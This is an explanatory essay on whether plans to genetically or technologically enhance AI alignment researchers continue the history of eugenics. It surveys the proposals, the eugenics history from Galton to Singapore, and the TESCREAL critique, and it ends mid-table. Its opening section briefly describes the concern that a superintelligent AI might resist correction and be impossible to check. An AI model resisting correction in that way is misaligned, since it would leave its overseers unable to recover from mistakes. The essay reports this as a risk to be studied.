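# Are plans to enhance AI researchers first a continuation of eugenics? The critics' case and the replies

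## What are enhancement-first proposals, and who would be enhanced?

An enhancement-first proposal is a plan to raise the intelligence of some humans before anyone builds superintelligence, so that those people can work out how to build it safely. Superintelligence means an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. The plans come from a small group of writers who expect a superintelligence built with today's methods to kill everyone. Critics see the plans as a return of eugenics, the movement that sought to improve human heredity by influencing who had children.

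Much of the dispute depends on who would be enhanced, at what age, by what method and with whose permission. The proponents' texts differ on all of these.

### Why some researchers expect present humans to fail

Alignment is the problem of making an AI's goals and conduct match what its makers or humanity intend. Developers train a modern AI on vast numbers of examples instead of writing out its goals, so they cannot look up what the finished system will pursue. They can retrain a chatbot if they notice it behaving badly, but a system much cleverer than its makers might resist correction, and they could then be unable to recover from even one serious mistake.

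Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, made that fear the thesis of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page in the book's online supplement, explains why they turned to human enhancement. They think people at the present human level cannot reliably tell a real solution to alignment from one that only feels like a solution, though they do not regard the problem as unsolvable.

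Yudkowsky and Soares use alchemy as an example of self-deception. People should be able to tell the difference between knowing how to turn lead into gold and merely believing they know, yet the alchemists repeatedly fooled themselves. Science usually survives such mistakes because experiments keep failing until researchers give up the theory, or die and are replaced by younger people. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligence doesn't allow such slow correction. They want people who reason more as Einstein did when he reached general relativity from slight evidence, long before anyone could test it with satellite clocks. They suggest that humans one or two steps beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might notice when they are rationalising, and might stop expecting an idea to work when it will not.

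Yudkowsky and Soares argue against asking an AI to do the research instead. They say that an AI able to solve a problem that defeats the best human researchers would already be clever enough to be dangerous, and that the researchers could not check its answer. They describe humans as "pre-aligned", meaning that the smartest people share the basic social motives of everyone else. *Upgrading the AI Safety Community*, a dialogue on the online forum LessWrong, quotes Yudkowsky's guess that "non-upgraded" researchers with a hundred years to work would settle on a plausible non-solution and kill everyone at the end of it.

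That is a guess, and nobody has a way to measure how hard alignment is. The link between more intelligence and better self-knowledge is also weaker than the alchemy example suggests. Isaac Newton, one of the most able thinkers of his century, spent years on alchemy. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that Newton was not intelligent enough, but then their claim is about people no one has ever met. They do hedge it throughout with "might".

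### What Yudkowsky and Soares propose

On their page, Yudkowsky and Soares describe "a crack team of genetically engineered supergeniuses" who would help steer the planet through the arrival of superintelligence. They present enhancement as one of many options that do not rely on AI, and the one they currently find most promising. They also call it very uncertain and say they are not experts in the biotechnology. They describe modest enhancement as good in its own right, so the AI emergency is not their only reason for supporting it.

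Yudkowsky and Soares insist that AI development has to stop first. They say enhancement is not a plan for surviving 2028 or 2032, and that it cannot run alongside a race between AI companies, because even brilliant people could not solve alignment under that time pressure. The idea requires many enhanced researchers with years or decades to work. Yudkowsky and Soares invite people who dislike human enhancement to join them in shutting down frontier AI, and to argue afterwards about whether governments should ban enhancement or subsidise it.

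Yudkowsky and Soares also concede that it is reasonable to fear a power grab. To address this, they would choose people who start out "visibly altruistic and charitable", raise their intelligence slowly, and have them work inside a well-designed institution. They do not say who would judge the altruism or design the institution, which is a large gap in a plan that gives a small group such a consequential task. They expect the problems to be tractable under those conditions. Solving them might not be easy, but they think it is far more feasible than growing a superintelligence with an incomprehensible mind and inhuman drives.

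Yudkowsky had made much the same case in a 2023 interview. He said a sane planet would halt AI and work on enhancing human intelligence, but he did not expect ours to do so. He called enhancement a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football. His other long shots included using brain feedback to train people to rationalise less, and making software copies of human brains. He doubted that genetically engineered humans would arrive in time. When the interviewer asked him to imagine a programme that bred people to be both friendlier and cleverer, Yudkowsky answered that selecting for one trait changes others too, and that a textbook on animal breeding would show the pitfalls.

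### Benson-Tilsen's argument

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who publishes under the name TsviBT, works on what he calls human intelligence amplification. In November 2025 he set out his reasons for believing that it lowers the risk of extinction from AI, as TsviBT, in *HIA and X-risk part 1*. The first reason he gives is deference: he thinks so partly because Yudkowsky does. The second borrows the reversal test, a device that the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord invented to expose an unthinking preference for things as they are. It runs in three steps:

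1. Would making many people less intelligent reduce the risk? Benson-Tilsen answers no.
2. Is the present level of human intelligence the best possible level for avoiding the risk? That would be a remarkable coincidence, and he finds it implausible.
3. If a lower level would be no better and the present level is not the best, a better one probably lies higher up. Raising intelligence would therefore probably reduce the risk.

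Benson-Tilsen says that this is not really a proof. The argument depends mostly on its first step, which is open to doubt because a less intelligent humanity would be slower to align a superintelligence but also slower to build one. Anyone who thinks the danger comes mainly from very clever people working at AI companies could answer yes to his opening question. He acknowledges this difficulty and replies that a society that channels its brightest people into lethal work has a deep fault, which will take brainpower to repair. That may be true, but society would have to repair the fault before the harm occurred.

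A stronger part of his case is that helping takes more knowledge than hurting. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but healing one takes a great deal of knowledge. He argues that an AI that wreaks havoc is likewise easier to make than one that benefits people, and since the makers get only one try, they must understand the problem in advance. New ideas therefore help careful people more than careless ones. This gives the reversal test some of the support it lacks on its own.

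The test applies to humanity at large, or at least to very many people. Benson-Tilsen argues that amplification would strengthen the majority's power to restrain dangerous minorities, but he stresses that this depends on wide availability. He warns that if only a few people can use the technology, a deviant minority might capture it and escape society's control, or the few who have it might become such a minority. This warning applies with some force to proposals to enhance a crack team.

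In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, a survey of the technical options, Benson-Tilsen sets the goal of creating many people seven standard deviations above the average in cognitive ability. On a bell curve, that is about one person in a trillion, so we would expect fewer than one among all the humans who have ever lived. He aims no higher because he thinks going further would add needless risk. Yudkowsky and Soares speak of "modest" enhancement, so they may have something different in mind.

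The Berkeley Genomics Project, a group that promotes the genetic route, gives the same motive in its appeal for funds, *Human intelligence amplification*. The group says that technical alignment is probably "far too difficult for the current generation of humans", and that the only hope is therefore to delay advanced AI until humans can solve the problem. Benson-Tilsen, one of several advisers on the awards, reports in *SFF's HSEE grant round; human intelligence amplification projects I'd like to see* (2026) that the philanthropic Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to grant $2–4 million that year to work on human self-enhancement and empowerment.

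### The routes

Proponents discuss two genetic methods that act before birth. They classify both as reprogenetics, which Benson-Tilsen defines in *New cause area* (2026) as biotechnology that lets parents make genomic choices on behalf of their future children.

Embryo selection builds on in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which a clinic fertilises several eggs outside the body and implants one of the embryos. Parents would choose among the embryos by polygenic score, a prediction of a trait that adds up the small effects of many genetic variants. Selection does not alter DNA, so the embryos a couple produces limit what it can achieve.

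Germline editing alters DNA in an embryo or in the cells that give rise to one, and the child can pass the changes on to later generations. Benson-Tilsen groups it with related techniques under germline engineering. A laboratory would produce a cell containing many genetic variants associated with high IQ, either by editing or by repeatedly selecting chromosomes, and a baby would grow from that cell. Benson-Tilsen says this is the method that will work. The main obstacle, he says, is that nobody fully understands how to put such a cell into the right epigenomic state (the chemical settings that govern which genes are active) for healthy development. He expects germline engineering to be the most politically contentious option.

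Other methods would change adults. *Significantly Enhancing Adult Intelligence With Gene Editing May Be Possible* (2023), by the pseudonymous writers GeneSmith and kman, argues for editing the brain cells of living people. Benson-Tilsen objects that the editing tools are hard to deliver to the brain and damage DNA, and that many of the relevant genes act in childhood. Electrodes could in principle link distant parts of one brain, or two people's brains, but he points out that present electrodes kill more neurons than they record. Enthusiasts also mention ultrasound stimulation and neurofeedback, in which a device signals to the user when the brain enters a desired state.

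Whole brain emulation means scanning a particular person's brain in enough detail for a computer to run a working copy of it. Nobody can yet do this for a human. Its appeal for alignment is speed. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a discussion among Anders Sandberg, Lisa Thiergart and the researcher known as davidad, a participant suggests that instead of making alignment researchers more productive, one could "run them faster". Davidad put the chance at about 70 per cent that certain proteins in nerve-cell membranes, which a map of the brain's wiring leaves out, would block the plan. Thiergart noted that efforts to emulate a tiny worm were still unfinished after more than ten years. Benson-Tilsen distrusts this route mainly because of its danger. In his earlier survey, he wrote that a half-successful emulation could amount to a breakthrough in dangerous AI, and that the copy's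 values might drift away from human ones.

The most common objection to the genetic routes is that they would take too long. Benson-Tilsen addresses it in *Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?*, where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means the kind that could soon take over the world. If such a system arrives within a decade or two, brilliant babies born today would still be children, or barely adults. He thinks that confidence in short timelines is misplaced, with or without a pause. Yudkowsky and Soares demand a halt to AI development first. The genetic plans can serve their stated purpose only if AGI is a long way off, either because it takes that long to build or because its development is halted.

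### Three kinds of recipient

These routes raise different moral questions because they act on people in different positions.

A consenting adult already exists, can weigh the risks and can refuse. An alignment researcher who agreed to an experimental brain treatment would be in roughly the same position as a volunteer in a medical trial. One could still ask whether the researcher felt free to say no, and who decided that they should have the treatment before others.

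With germline engineering, parents choose the embryo or the edits, and the future child has no say. Benson-Tilsen lists this among the drawbacks ("The baby can't consent") and adds that the technology could also make the baby more likely to be exceptionally healthy and sane. That addition concerns the child's welfare and does not answer the objection. Nobody can commit the child to AI research in advance either, because a person born with extraordinary gifts may prefer music. Benson-Tilsen accepts this when he describes his aim as enabling people to be geniuses "if they so choose". The genetic route therefore produces people, some of whom might take up alignment about twenty years later, rather than enhancing existing AI researchers.

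A copied person consents once, before the scan, and others may then run that mind many times. Each copy would remember agreeing, but none would have had the chance to refuse before it existed. Unlike treating a volunteer, copying also multiplies one person's values and judgement, so whoever chooses the people to copy decides whose values and judgement spread. Copies of a few people might eventually outnumber everyone else working on a problem.

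### Whom the texts name

Yudkowsky and Soares name no individuals to be enhanced, including themselves. They refer to augmented humans, "a large number of upgraded researchers" and the crack team, and they mention no nation, class or ancestry. The only character trait they ask for at the outset is visible altruism. Benson-Tilsen's intended recipients are parents and their future children, as many as possible. He does not nominate himself either, and he lists wide access among the questions a responsible project must answer.

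Some people in the field nominate themselves or their friends. In the dialogue *Upgrading the AI Safety Community*, one speaker says that community is among the world's best candidates to "be the first to ride each wave" of intelligence enhancement. The dialogue also mentions emulating the brains of top alignment researchers as a possible large project. One speaker says that the more extreme members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, should volunteer their brains for safety trials before anyone tries the technology on "people like Yudkowsky, Christiano, Sutskever, or Wentworth", all known for work on AI. Under this proposal, some people would bear the risk so that more valued people could have a safer product. The other speaker would probably volunteer, but says it would be "pretty horrific" to put heavy social pressure on people to experiment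 on their brains. In a discussion of brain feedback, one speaker also predicts that "as we go along we'll be creating even better people".

*Alignment as uploading with more steps* is a plainer case of self-nomination. In it, a researcher proposes to make AI safe by having it imitate a particular human until it becomes, in effect, a copy of that person. The researcher's goal is "to become one of the early emulations" and to shape the culture and rules of the society that follows. In the comments, the researcher admits to having no guarantee of a place but promises to "fight to make it happen", and would then probably upload many rationalists, members of the community around LessWrong, in the second batch. Under the plan, more than ten people would be uploaded once the technology is well tested, and eventually perhaps everyone. The first few batches would be carefully selected by "philosophical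 competence". One commenter objected that such a group would not represent humanity, because they believed philosophical competence goes with atheism. Another feared that faithful copies of some humans, such as a charming and almost completely amoral chief executive, would be as dangerous as any hostile AI.

Both posts are informal, and neither describes a funded programme. They show that alignment researchers have proposed themselves and their associates as early candidates for adult treatments and for copying, but neither post proposes that the researchers' own children come first.

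### Transhumanism, eugenics and the charge

Transhumanism is the view that people should be free to use technology to go beyond present human limits of mind, body and lifespan. Someone can support an enhancement-first proposal without being a transhumanist if they see enhancement only as an emergency measure. In practice the two views often go together, and the Yudkowsky and Soares page leans toward transhumanism because it also praises enhancement for its own sake.

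The English scientist Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. As a working definition, it means an organised effort to improve a population's heredity by influencing who has children, or which children are born, based on a judgement about whose traits are better. Positive eugenics encourages births among people judged superior, and negative eugenics prevents births among people judged inferior. Many governments practised negative eugenics by force in the twentieth century. Some writers reserve the word for coercion and state programmes, while others apply it to parents who freely choose their children's genes, a practice that some of its defenders call liberal eugenics.

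Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile P. Torres, a philosopher, argue that the movements behind such plans, which they group under the acronym TESCREAL, descend from twentieth-century eugenics and still rank people by intelligence, as it did. In their view, a project to give superior minds to a chosen few, who would then decide the future for everyone else, continues eugenics even if nobody uses force.

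## What did eugenicists do, and how is transhumanism connected to them?

The history behind Gebru and Torres's claim begins with Galton, a cousin of Charles Darwin, who wanted gifted people to have more children. Many of his followers cared more about stopping other people from having children, and governments gave them the power to do so. Others kept Galton's aim and relied on volunteers, money or privileges. The dispute about enhancement depends largely on these less familiar schemes.

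### Galton's eminent families

For *Hereditary Genius* (1869), Galton picked out several hundred men he considered eminent, including judges, statesmen, scientists and poets, and counted their eminent relatives. He found far more than he would have expected by chance, and close relatives were more likely to be eminent than distant ones. He concluded that people inherit ability. But eminent Victorians also gave their sons money, schooling and introductions, so the same pattern could appear without any inherited talent. Galton anticipated this objection and replied that the relatives whom popes had adopted and promoted enjoyed similar advantages but seldom achieved much, though he never compiled proper figures for them.

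He measured ability by reputation. A man counted as gifted if society had already honoured him, which left out nearly all women and anyone too poor to get an education.

In an 1865 essay, Galton described the kind of state he wanted. It would examine young people for talent, character and health, introduce the best of them to one another, and give the couples money to marry early. He later complained in *Inquiries into Human Faculty and Its Development*, the book in which he introduced the word "eugenics", that people did not yet see the deliberate furthering of evolution as a "religious duty". The historian Ingrid Dunér quotes this complaint in *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism* (2025).

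Galton's scheme would not have forced anyone to marry, but it assumed that officials could rank families by worth and that the nation needed more children from the highest-ranked. Some people still share his worry about who has children. *Defending eugenics*, a recent paper, cites his work on families and suggests that career women who keep pets or adopt instead of having children of their own may be harming the gene pool.

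### Compulsory sterilisation

American eugenicists ran some "positive" programmes, meaning ones that encouraged people they considered fit to have children. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eugenics* (2014) describes "Fitter Family" contests at county fairs, where families competed for prizes much as farmers entered livestock. State legislators put more effort into preventing births. Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilisation law in 1907, and Washington and California followed two years later.

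Many of the early laws had legal flaws, so Harry Laughlin, superintendent of a research body called the Eugenics Record Office, drafted a model law for other states to copy. *Kallmann Syndrome*, an article on a psychiatrist who supported eugenics, lists the people legislators considered for sterilisation, including the "feeble-minded", the insane, criminals, epileptics, alcoholics, blind and deaf people, and the poor.

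Virginia adopted a version of Laughlin's law in 1924, and the superintendent of a state institution chose a young woman named Carrie Buck for the test case. She had become pregnant, by her own account through rape, and her foster family then had her committed. Officials claimed that Buck, her mother and her baby daughter were all mentally deficient, though the daughter later did well at school before she died at eight. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the Supreme Court upheld the law eight to one. *Medical genetics and genomic medicine in the United States of America* recounts that many more state laws followed.

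Historians usually estimate that American eugenics programmes sterilised more than 60,000 people, about a third of them in California. The last official programmes ended in the late 1970s, and three states have since passed laws to compensate survivors. Besides using force, eugenicists often misunderstood what they were trying to remove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many mistook poverty, vagrancy and prostitution for inherited traits.

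German officials had studied American methods, and Laughlin's proposal served as a model for the Nazi law of July 1933. That law covered people with conditions such as schizophrenia, epilepsy, hereditary blindness and deafness, and "congenital feeble-mindedness", a label that doctors could stretch to fit people who were merely poor or disobedient. Special courts of one judge and two doctors decided the cases. Doctors sterilised about 400,000 people under the law, and several thousand died from the operation. In 1939 the regime began murdering patients in institutions. It gassed about 70,000 of them in the first two years and killed many more with drugs and starvation. Some of the staff then ran death camps in occupied Poland. The murder of six million Jews also grew out of an antisemitism much older than eugenics, but the two programmes shared staff, methods and the language of national health.

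The Scandinavian programmes are harder to judge. Denmark passed a sterilisation law in 1929, and Norway and Sweden did so in 1934. Sweden recorded about 63,000 sterilisations between 1935 and 1975, more than 90% of them on women, and Norway recorded roughly 40,000. These totals include women who asked for the operation because they were ill or wanted no more children, so they do not measure how many people the state coerced. Many others signed a consent form because officials had made sterilisation a condition for leaving an institution or getting an abortion. Sweden began to compensate victims in 1999. Sweden and Norway were both democracies, and social democrats governed them for much of the period.

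### Eugenics on the left

Eugenics had supporters across the political spectrum. Sidney Webb, a leader of Britain's Fabian socialists, thought a eugenicist could not leave reproduction to individuals. "He must interfere, interfere, interfere!" he wrote.

Geneticists were also divided. *Eugenics and the Genetics Society* (Aylward, Fairbanks and colleagues, 2026) reports that some early geneticists avidly supported the movement, others openly opposed it, and others kept their distance. Its examples include three past presidents of the British society. Ronald Fisher, a founder of modern statistics, was a committed eugenicist. Lionel Penrose, a doctor who studied intellectual disability, opposed the movement and had his university chair renamed from eugenics to human genetics. J. B. S. Haldane, a Marxist, attacked the class prejudice and bad science behind sterilisation proposals but remained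 interested in improving human heredity.

Hermann Muller, an American geneticist who later won a Nobel Prize for showing that X-rays cause mutations, held similar views. In *Out of the Night* (1935), he called eugenics a "hopelessly perverted movement" of racial and class prejudice. He also argued that gross inequality hid many of the real hereditary differences between individuals, because nobody could tell what a child had inherited if the child grew up hungry and untaught. He therefore wanted social equality partly because it would make comparisons of people's genes fairer. Dunér points out that for Julian Huxley, an ally of Muller's, wanting to equalise people's surroundings did not necessarily mean regarding people as equals.

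In 1939 an American news agency asked geneticists how to improve the heredity of the world's population most effectively. Muller drafted most of the reply, which became known as the Geneticists' Manifesto, and Haldane and Huxley were among its signers. They rejected the belief that any race or class had a monopoly on good genes. They asked for economic security for parents, help for working mothers and access to birth control. Once those reforms were in place, they wanted people to choose voluntarily to have children with better heredity, using artificial insemination if they wished. They wanted to promote health, intelligence and a co-operative temperament. They thought everyone might come to regard genius as a birthright within a fairly small number of generations.

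That hope resembles Benson-Tilsen's wish to let as many people as possible be geniuses if they choose, though the similarity does not show that he got the idea from eugenicists. Leading eugenicists once wanted enhancement to be voluntary and open to everyone, so those two features are not enough to separate a proposal from the history of eugenics.

### Muller's plan for outstanding fathers

In *Out of the Night*, Muller proposed that women should be free to conceive by artificial insemination with sperm from exceptional men. In 1936, while working in Moscow, he sent Stalin the book with a letter recommending the idea. According to *Human genetics in troubled times and places*, Stalin had the book translated and was appalled, and the letter helped set off the destruction of Soviet genetics. But the field was already under political attack, so the letter was at most one cause.

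Muller returned to the plan in the late 1950s and early 1960s. By then he wanted a bank of frozen sperm from Nobel laureates or other eminent scientists, and he called the method "germinal choice". Couples would read about the donors and choose for themselves. He suggested waiting until long after a donor's death to use the sperm, so that people could judge the donor's life without being swayed by his fame.

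The parents would have chosen freely, but only from a catalogue that someone else had compiled. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a history of debates about the new biology, records that critics asked who would have the authority to decide. Others called the plan a threat to sexual morality, or thought it reduced human beings to their genes. Muller's own choices show why critics were right to ask who would decide. In 1935 his examples of great men included Lenin and Marx, but he left them out of his later lists. Like Galton, he also relied on a man's reputation as evidence of his heredity. Muller died in 1967 without opening the bank, so the plan harmed nobody and produced no children to study.

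### The Repository for Germinal Choice

Robert Graham, a businessman who had made a fortune from shatterproof spectacle lenses, tried to put Muller's idea into practice. Around 1980 he opened a sperm bank in California, the Repository for Germinal Choice. Graham picked the donors, at first looking for Nobel laureates in science. Married women who met his requirements could choose among the donors using written descriptions from the bank.

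Newspapers called Graham's bank the Nobel Prize sperm bank, but *So You Want Your Child to Be a Genius?* reports that only three laureates ever contributed and none had a child through it. One was William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor, who publicly defended eugenics and had proposed paying people with low IQs to be sterilised. When he announced that he was a donor, other laureates stayed away. Graham had to relax his standards, and by the time the bank closed in 1999 its donors had fathered 215 children. A man listed as Donor Coral #36 fathered at least 30 of them. His catalogue entry reads more like an advertisement than a measurement of heritable traits. It praised him as a published author who "excels in mathematics" and was also "very good looking" and easy-going.

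Nobody forced the women to use the bank, and many were glad to know something about their donor. Any harm fell on the children, who had no say. Some grew up knowing that an admirer of genius had arranged their conception. One of the best known, Doron Blake, said as an adult that the idea of breeding geniuses had been a mistake. No researcher systematically compared the children with similar children from other donors, so we can learn almost nothing from the Repository about whether choosing such fathers works. The 215 births were also too few to noticeably affect the heredity of a country where several million babies are born each year.

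People still use Graham's general idea, though his bank has closed. They now shop for sperm and egg donors by health, intelligence, athletic ability or looks, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The encyclopedia counts this as positive eugenics, and also as partly negative eugenics because class and racial prejudice discourage some women from reproducing.

### Singapore's graduate mothers

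In the 1980s Singapore's government used incentives to influence which women had children. In August 1983 the prime minister, Lee Kuan Yew, warned that women with university degrees were marrying late or not at all and having too few children, while women with little schooling had more. He said that about 80 per cent of a person's ability came from heredity. The following year the government gave priority in primary school admission to the children of graduate mothers who had at least three. It expanded tax relief for educated mothers and set up an agency to help graduates meet and marry. It also offered 10,000 Singapore dollars to poor, less educated women who agreed to be sterilised after one or two children.

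Hardly any of this involved legal compulsion, but the cash offer put pressure on women who badly needed the money. Giving graduates' children priority in school admissions left fewer places for other children. A degree was also a poor guide to heredity in a country where many families had only recently been able to send daughters to university. Many graduates disliked the scheme as much as everyone else did. In the December 1984 election, the ruling party's share of the vote fell by about twelve percentage points, though voters had other grievances too. The government withdrew the school priority in 1985 but kept the matchmaking agency and some of the tax incentives.

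Muller and Graham offered women a choice of father and did not interfere with anyone else's decisions about having children, whereas Lee's government rewarded one group for having children and paid another to stop. Singapore's programme is therefore much closer to the older eugenics, although it punished nobody for refusing.

### Julian Huxley and the word "transhumanism"

The clearest personal link between eugenics and transhumanism is Julian Huxley, an English evolutionary biologist and the first head of UNESCO. Riskin (2026), in *Eugenics and the Modern Synthesis, Part II*, writes that Huxley "personifies" the conjunction of genetics and eugenics. He became a Fellow of the Eugenics Society in 1925, joined its council in 1931, and was its vice-president from 1937 to 1944 and its president from 1959 to 1962.

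In the 1920s, Dunér reports, Huxley supported segregating and sterilising people doctors called feeble-minded, and wanted society to control who could have children. In 1929 he and the psychiatrist C. P. Blacker planned a sterilisation clinic at a London hospital, but legal problems stopped them. Two years later, in a book with H. G. Wells, he wrote that people they called "unteachable" might be "bribed or otherwise persuaded" to accept voluntary sterilisation. By 1934 he was saying that no responsible person would propose compulsion. Ruling out compulsion is a weak safeguard if the person taking the bribe may not understand the operation. Huxley sat on a committee that campaigned to legalise eugenic sterilisation, but Britain never did so.

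Huxley settled on the word "transhumanism" in a private note of 11 February 1951, in which he asked, "Why not Transhumanism for the religion of the future?" He had come across "transhuman" in a play by T. S. Eliot. Others had already used similar words, including the French engineer Jean Coutrot in 1937. Huxley introduced the term in a lecture in Washington in April 1951, and it reached a wider public through a short essay in 1957.

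In that essay, *Transhumanism* (1957), Huxley compares humanity to someone who has suddenly become managing director of "the business of evolution". He says our job is to realise human possibilities as fully as we can, mostly through social means such as better education, more beautiful towns, and training in what he calls spiritual development. He never uses the word "eugenics" and proposes no selective breeding. He comes closest when he writes that we must aim at "quality of people, not mere quantity", but he uses this to argue for slowing population growth. He hopes that the species will transcend itself "in its entirety", with "man remaining man".

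This essay alone gives little reason to connect transhumanism with eugenics, but Huxley's other writings give better ones. In 1936 he argued that people needed a new, almost religious attitude to overcome their dislike of artificial insemination, and he predicted that eugenics would become part of "the religion of the future", the phrase he applied to transhumanism fifteen years later. Dunér also shows from Huxley's notes that he treated transhumanism as largely another name for "evolutionary humanism", the outlook he had been developing for decades, which had long included eugenics.

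Some critics go further and say that Huxley chose the new word to avoid saying "eugenics" after the Nazis had disgraced it. The transhumanist writer John Niman discusses one version of this claim in *Transhumanism and Eugenics* (2012). The claim is hard to believe because Huxley supported eugenics openly. He became president of the Eugenics Society two years after the essay appeared, and in 1962 he published a paper called "Eugenics in Evolutionary Perspective".

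### What the later movement inherited

In 1962 Huxley, Muller and Haldane took part in a London symposium called "Man and His Future". An article on the website Seen and Unseen cites Huxley's role in that meeting to support its claim that transhumanism is "just eugenics in a new guise". The symposium shows that leading eugenicists were discussing how biology might remake humanity, but not what the founders of the organised transhumanist movement learned from them a generation later.

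Those founders were mostly writers, philosophers and entrepreneurs. Max More, a philosopher, helped launch the magazine *Extropy* in 1988 and then the Extropy Institute, whose members wanted to use technology to live much longer and think much better. The World Transhumanist Association was founded in 1998. A transhumanist web page, *Julian Huxley and Transhumanism*, credits Huxley with the word "transhumanism" but dates its modern sense to More and his colleagues.

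Much of what More's circle believed came from other sources. Its members were strongly libertarian and distrusted the kind of planning that Huxley had favoured in the 1930s. In one lecture, More asked how humanity could transform itself without "central control and social engineering". He admired the Scientific Revolution so much that he proposed a new calendar starting in 1620, the year Francis Bacon published *Novum Organum*. The movement also drew on futurists of the 1960s and 1970s such as Robert Ettinger, who promoted freezing the dead so doctors might one day revive them. When More and Natasha Vita-More edited *The Transhumanist Reader* in 2013, they included more than forty essays but left out Huxley's.

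Even so, the movement shared several of Huxley's central ideas. He had long argued that humans are not the end of evolution, that evolution is speeding up, and that people can now direct it. Dunér thinks these ideas reached the later transhumanists partly through the futurists, some of whom had read him. She does not call him the movement's founder, and she accepts that the wider cultural and technological trends would probably have run the same course if he had never coined the word.

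Transhumanism also traces back to Haldane, whom transhumanists acknowledge more willingly than Huxley, so the history they tell about themselves includes eugenics even if Huxley is left out. Nick Bostrom, a co-founder of the World Transhumanist Association, treats Haldane's 1923 lecture *Daedalus* as an early landmark of the tradition. In it Haldane imagines a future in which children grow outside the womb and come from a small number of selected men and women, so that each generation improves on the last. He was not recommending a state programme, and in the same lecture he mocked the eugenic official as part policeman, part priest and part procurer.

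### Where historians disagree

Elise Bohan, who has written a detailed history of transhumanism, calls the supposed link with Huxley an "error". She thinks he may have used the word "transhumanism" first but developed none of the movement's core ideas. More and Vita-More say much the same. Dunér points out that Bohan based her conclusion on their remarks. This weakens her conclusion, because they have an obvious interest in keeping eugenics out of the story of their movement's origins.

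Dunér also compares Huxley's ideas with themes that Bohan herself treats as central to transhumanism. They include a scientific worldview, the wish to become posthuman, the deliberate direction of evolution, its acceleration, and concern about threats to human survival. Dunér argues that Huxley belongs in the history of transhumanism by these criteria. The wish to become posthuman is the most doubtful match, because humans remain human in the 1957 essay. Dunér replies that Huxley elsewhere imagined superhumans and perhaps even a new species.

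Alison Bashford, a historian of science, sees still more continuity. She argues that the only real difference is that Huxley was concerned with the species, while today's transhumanists put individual choice first. Andrew Pilsch, a literary scholar, disagrees, saying that Huxley's essay was the first to make the individual the central unit of change. The essay supports Bashford, since Huxley contrasts a few people transcending themselves "sporadically" with the whole of humanity doing so.

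The move towards individual choice was nevertheless gradual. In 1926 Huxley was already dismissing the idea that eugenics needed "eugenic policemen" as a travesty. Dunér gives another example from 1935, when the eugenicist Herbert Brewer suggested that parents who used a chosen donor would feel a deeper bond with their child. In 2003 Bostrom speculated that some parents might find it easier to love a child whom enhancement had made bright, beautiful and healthy. Nothing suggests that Bostrom took the idea from Brewer, but the resemblance makes it hard to claim that appeals to parents' wishes began only after eugenics had ended.

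Historians also disagree about whether eugenics ended. Daniel Kevles holds that the Nazi crimes largely discredited it as a social programme. Many eugenics societies changed their names after the war, but doctors kept sterilising people under the old laws for decades. Marius Turda argues that eugenic ideas persist in many countries (Turda and Mannheimer, 2025, *Eugenics is an integral aspect of our global scientific and political culture*). Nathaniel Comfort finds a "eugenic impulse", the wish both to relieve suffering and to perfect human beings, throughout modern medical genetics.

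Dunér prefers Comfort's term to calling transhumanists the heirs of eugenics, because many people who use genetic tests or fertility treatment share the impulse without ever having heard of transhumanism. But the term is so broad that it does little to help decide which practices are wrong. It puts a couple trying to avoid a fatal childhood disease in the same tradition as Graham and his search for laureates.

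The historian Diane Paul has noticed that supporters and opponents of enhancement both tend to describe eugenics as state brutality. Supporters can then say that parents who choose freely have nothing to do with it, while opponents can discredit a proposal simply by calling it eugenics. But Muller's sperm bank and the Geneticists' Manifesto, the closest historical parallels to current enhancement proposals, do not fit that description.

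## What does the TESCREAL critique argue, and how have its targets replied?

Gebru and Torres made their full case in "The TESCREAL bundle", published in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. They criticize the race to build AGI, which here means roughly an AI that could do any intellectual task a person can. Human enhancement matters to their argument because they trace that race back to transhumanism, and transhumanism back to eugenics.

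Gebru became known for research on bias in AI systems. Torres was a longtermist, someone who thinks the far future should weigh very heavily in present decisions, until around 2019. The two invented the acronym to save space. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a 2023 public conversation, Torres recalls that they could hardly mention someone like Bostrom without listing all the movements he belonged to. Gebru says she already suspected a link between eugenics and AGI research but was surprised by how direct it was.

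### The argument step by step

Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises the paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, and Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* goes through its evidence section by section. Written out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs like this:

1. Eugenics came in two waves. The first, which lasted from Galton until about the 1970s, tried to change populations over many generations by influencing who had children. The second began in the 1990s, when new technologies seemed to make it possible to improve people within one generation.
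2. First-wave eugenicists developed transhumanism, and the other six TESCREAL ideologies have close ties to it. All seven therefore share an ancestry in eugenics.
3. The seven communities overlap. Many of the same people belong to several of them, and the same billionaires pay for them.
4. All seven combine a hope that technology will bring utopia with a fear that it will bring an apocalypse.
5. The prejudices of first-wave eugenicists, including racism, ableism and contempt for the poor, are still widespread in these communities.
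6. These ideologies drive the race to build AGI, even though many people who work on AGI do not hold them.
7. The race to build AGI therefore continues the eugenic tradition. Researchers should abandon it and build well-defined systems for particular purposes.

The charge of eugenics depends on the second and fifth premises, about ancestry and prejudice. Without them, Gebru and Torres would be describing a rich, well-connected group with grand ideas about technology, and would have little reason to mention Galton.

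The first premise depends on what counts as eugenics. In the Truthdig conversation, Torres says the two waves differ mainly in method, with the first relying on selective breeding and the second on technology. Most defenders of enhancement would say the main difference is consent. Torres replies that liberal eugenics would restrict freedom in practice. The rest of the argument can be tested without settling this disagreement.

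### Do all seven ideologies descend from eugenics?

Globaia also lists the connection to eugenics that Gebru and Torres draw for each ideology:

| Ideology | Central idea | Connection to eugenics |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to go beyond human limits | Julian Huxley, a leading eugenicist, popularised the word |
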